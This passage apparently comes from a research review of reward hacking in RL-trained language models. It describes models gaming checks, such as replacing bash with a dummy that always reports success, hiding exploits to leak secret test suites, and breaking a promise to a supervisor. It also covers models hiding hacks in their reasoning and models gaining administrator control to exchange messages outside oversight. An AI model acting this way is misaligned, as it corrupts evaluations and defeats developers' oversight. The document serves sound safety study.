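- Improving at a task in one way does not help with the other.
- Effects from different environments simply add up.
- Training uses all the environments in parallel.

The third assumption works against reward-seeking, because a policy that reasons about reward could presumably still use its ordinary programming skills. If s rose along with l, it would be harder for l to overtake s. On the other hand, the model doesn't account for the length of the extra reasoning, which matters if developers penalise long outputs.

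Nobody has yet validated the model on real training runs, and its author thinks existing runs are too complicated to test it. The post suggests building small experiments in which researchers control the skill gap and the starting rate of reward-seeking, then checking whether adding environments lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting rate. Until then, the critical numbers show how diversity could matter, but they do not predict what a particular training run will produce.

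### Two models with a toolkit of hacks

Yudelson and Ivanov came closer to testing the idea in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments with exploitable rewards, without using a KL penalty or telling the models which exploits existed. They also varied how the tests worked so that the models could not rely on one memorised trick.

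GPT-OSS found such a trick anyway. It replaced bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reported success, which let it bypass tests it could not overwrite. The researchers had expected that defeating those tests would require real reasoning. In the training environments, the models tried one strategy after another until a hack worked, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it began.

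Hacking carried over only partly to new environments. Both models attempted it more often than their untrained versions, including on *ImpossibleBench* and in a chess task against a strong program. In another unfamiliar task, the researchers expected the model to speed up a computation by acquiring extra processors. Instead, it did the long calculations in advance and reused the results while the timer ran. But during training, models had already learned to compute answers before a timer started, so the model may have been reusing that exploit.

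The models also missed exploits that the researchers thought obvious. In a maze task, a model could have searched the file system for the reward function. It rarely did, but when it did, it successfully exploited what it found. In a number-guessing task, both models chose the most rewarding action if they came across it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. Yudelson and Ivanov report that in such failures the model often tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped.

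A planner that knew how to search would have continued after the first failure, because that is when it needs a substitute. Yudelson and Ivanov therefore think that training taught a broad toolkit of hacks and a weak drive to use them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. This fits a kludge better than a reward-seeker. They caution that the training may have been too short or poorly tuned, that almost all the environments involved software engineering, and that a small length penalty may have discouraged exploration. Their result is evidence about these two models after this training, and longer runs might produce a more persistent search.

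Yudelson and Ivanov also added a prompt partway through training that strongly forbade reward hacking. Hacking and reward both fell, but soon rose again. Similarly, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking in four open models but did not prevent it. In Yudelson and Ivanov's study, training still rewarded hacks, so it could teach the model to ignore the prohibition. The later rise in hacking is therefore evidence of learning through training updates and does not show that the model reasoned its way around a rule.

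A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports that models often hid hacks or described them as measures against hacking. One model could still identify the same techniques as reward hacks when the researchers asked. GPT-OSS's open "let's cheat" is useful evidence of a search, but a model that writes no such statement may still have searched.

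### Following the grader over the course of training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares checkpoints from a single run of OpenAI's o3 to find out whether reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to reward. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader preferred a coding style f while another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it. The researchers then measured how often each copy used f and calculated

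gap = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite)

where R is the rate of f and logit is the log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better for the task.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, which suggests that the model was not simply becoming more responsive to all documents. But on two of the four main evaluations, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

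The researchers also tested a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded task completion and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
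| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents shifted the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and nearly 70 at the late one. A second honesty test showed a similar pattern.

This is direct evidence about training, because the checkpoints come from the same run, although other runs may differ. It also shows that a model can change what it does after learning what a grader rewards, without first receiving reward for the new behaviour. That is one part of what a planner does when a penalty changes its options. The other part is finding an option, and here the documents or the task had already supplied it. (The weights also changed, since the researchers used fine-tuning to alter the model's beliefs.)

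Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to versions of GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 that another group had trained to hack tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. They infer that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders rather than a set of specific tricks.

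That result need not conflict with the toolkit explanation, because the two studies measured different abilities. A model may readily adopt a style that it predicts a grader will rate highly, yet stop searching for an unknown exploit after one failed attempt. Finding a substitute after an unfamiliar block requires both adapting to the grader and continuing to search after failure. On present evidence, reinforcement learning can considerably strengthen adaptation to the grader, but persistent search remains unreliable outside the training environments.

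### What agents do in evaluations

Evaluations of the strongest models test fixed weights, so they can reveal exploits that a model finds within one attempt. They provide little evidence about which part of training produced this ability, because outsiders rarely know which tasks the model was trained on.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

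Cheating was common enough to make the main measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

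METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It also warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The examples show a capable model using multi-step exploits, but METR does not describe blocking one exploit and then seeing the same model find another.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the stronger claim that agents often escalate when developers close one way of cheating. In Rogero's account, agents that cannot find leaked answers on the web go to GitHub for a test's source code, and if developers restrict GitHub, they look for workarounds or for copies on other sites. Rogero assembles this sequence from different models and tests, so although it resembles a planner moving down its list of options, it does not show a single agent doing so. The clearest example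 of a single step comes from the Qwen team, whose agents tried other commands after the team blocked certain GitHub actions.

The review's summaries are also sometimes simpler than the originals. Rogero writes that o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed, but he doesn't mention the mixed results on two evaluations. He reports conflicting studies on whether more capable models hack more often. Two found that they generally do, each with an exception for one developer's models, and a third found the opposite. More capability may give a model more ways to cheat, but it also lets the model solve more tasks honestly.

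Some developers have seen the same kind of shortcut in both training and evaluation. The *Maco-RL* project's models retrieved a fix from the version history in one environment, and copied code from a build folder in another and from a parallel source directory in a third. This could reflect a general search for existing solutions or several separate habits. Because these routes were open in different environments, the examples do not show how a model responds when one of them is closed.

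*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another family of models, describes using a "hack agent" to search coding environments for exploits before training. The agent found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover. They repeated the process until the agent could find no more. Deliberate search can therefore find substitutes that ordinary training has not yet revealed, so the observed hacks are a poor guide to what a policy could find if it began to search the same way.

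The most serious case in MIRI's review involves both reasoning and training. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system to exchange messages, and eventually gained administrator control. In July 2026 OpenAI revoked that access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. They had replaced a blocked strategy in a large system, outside any planned experiment. But because training continued after the patch, we can't tell from this account whether the models worked out the new route by reasoning during their attempts or whether further updates reinforced it.
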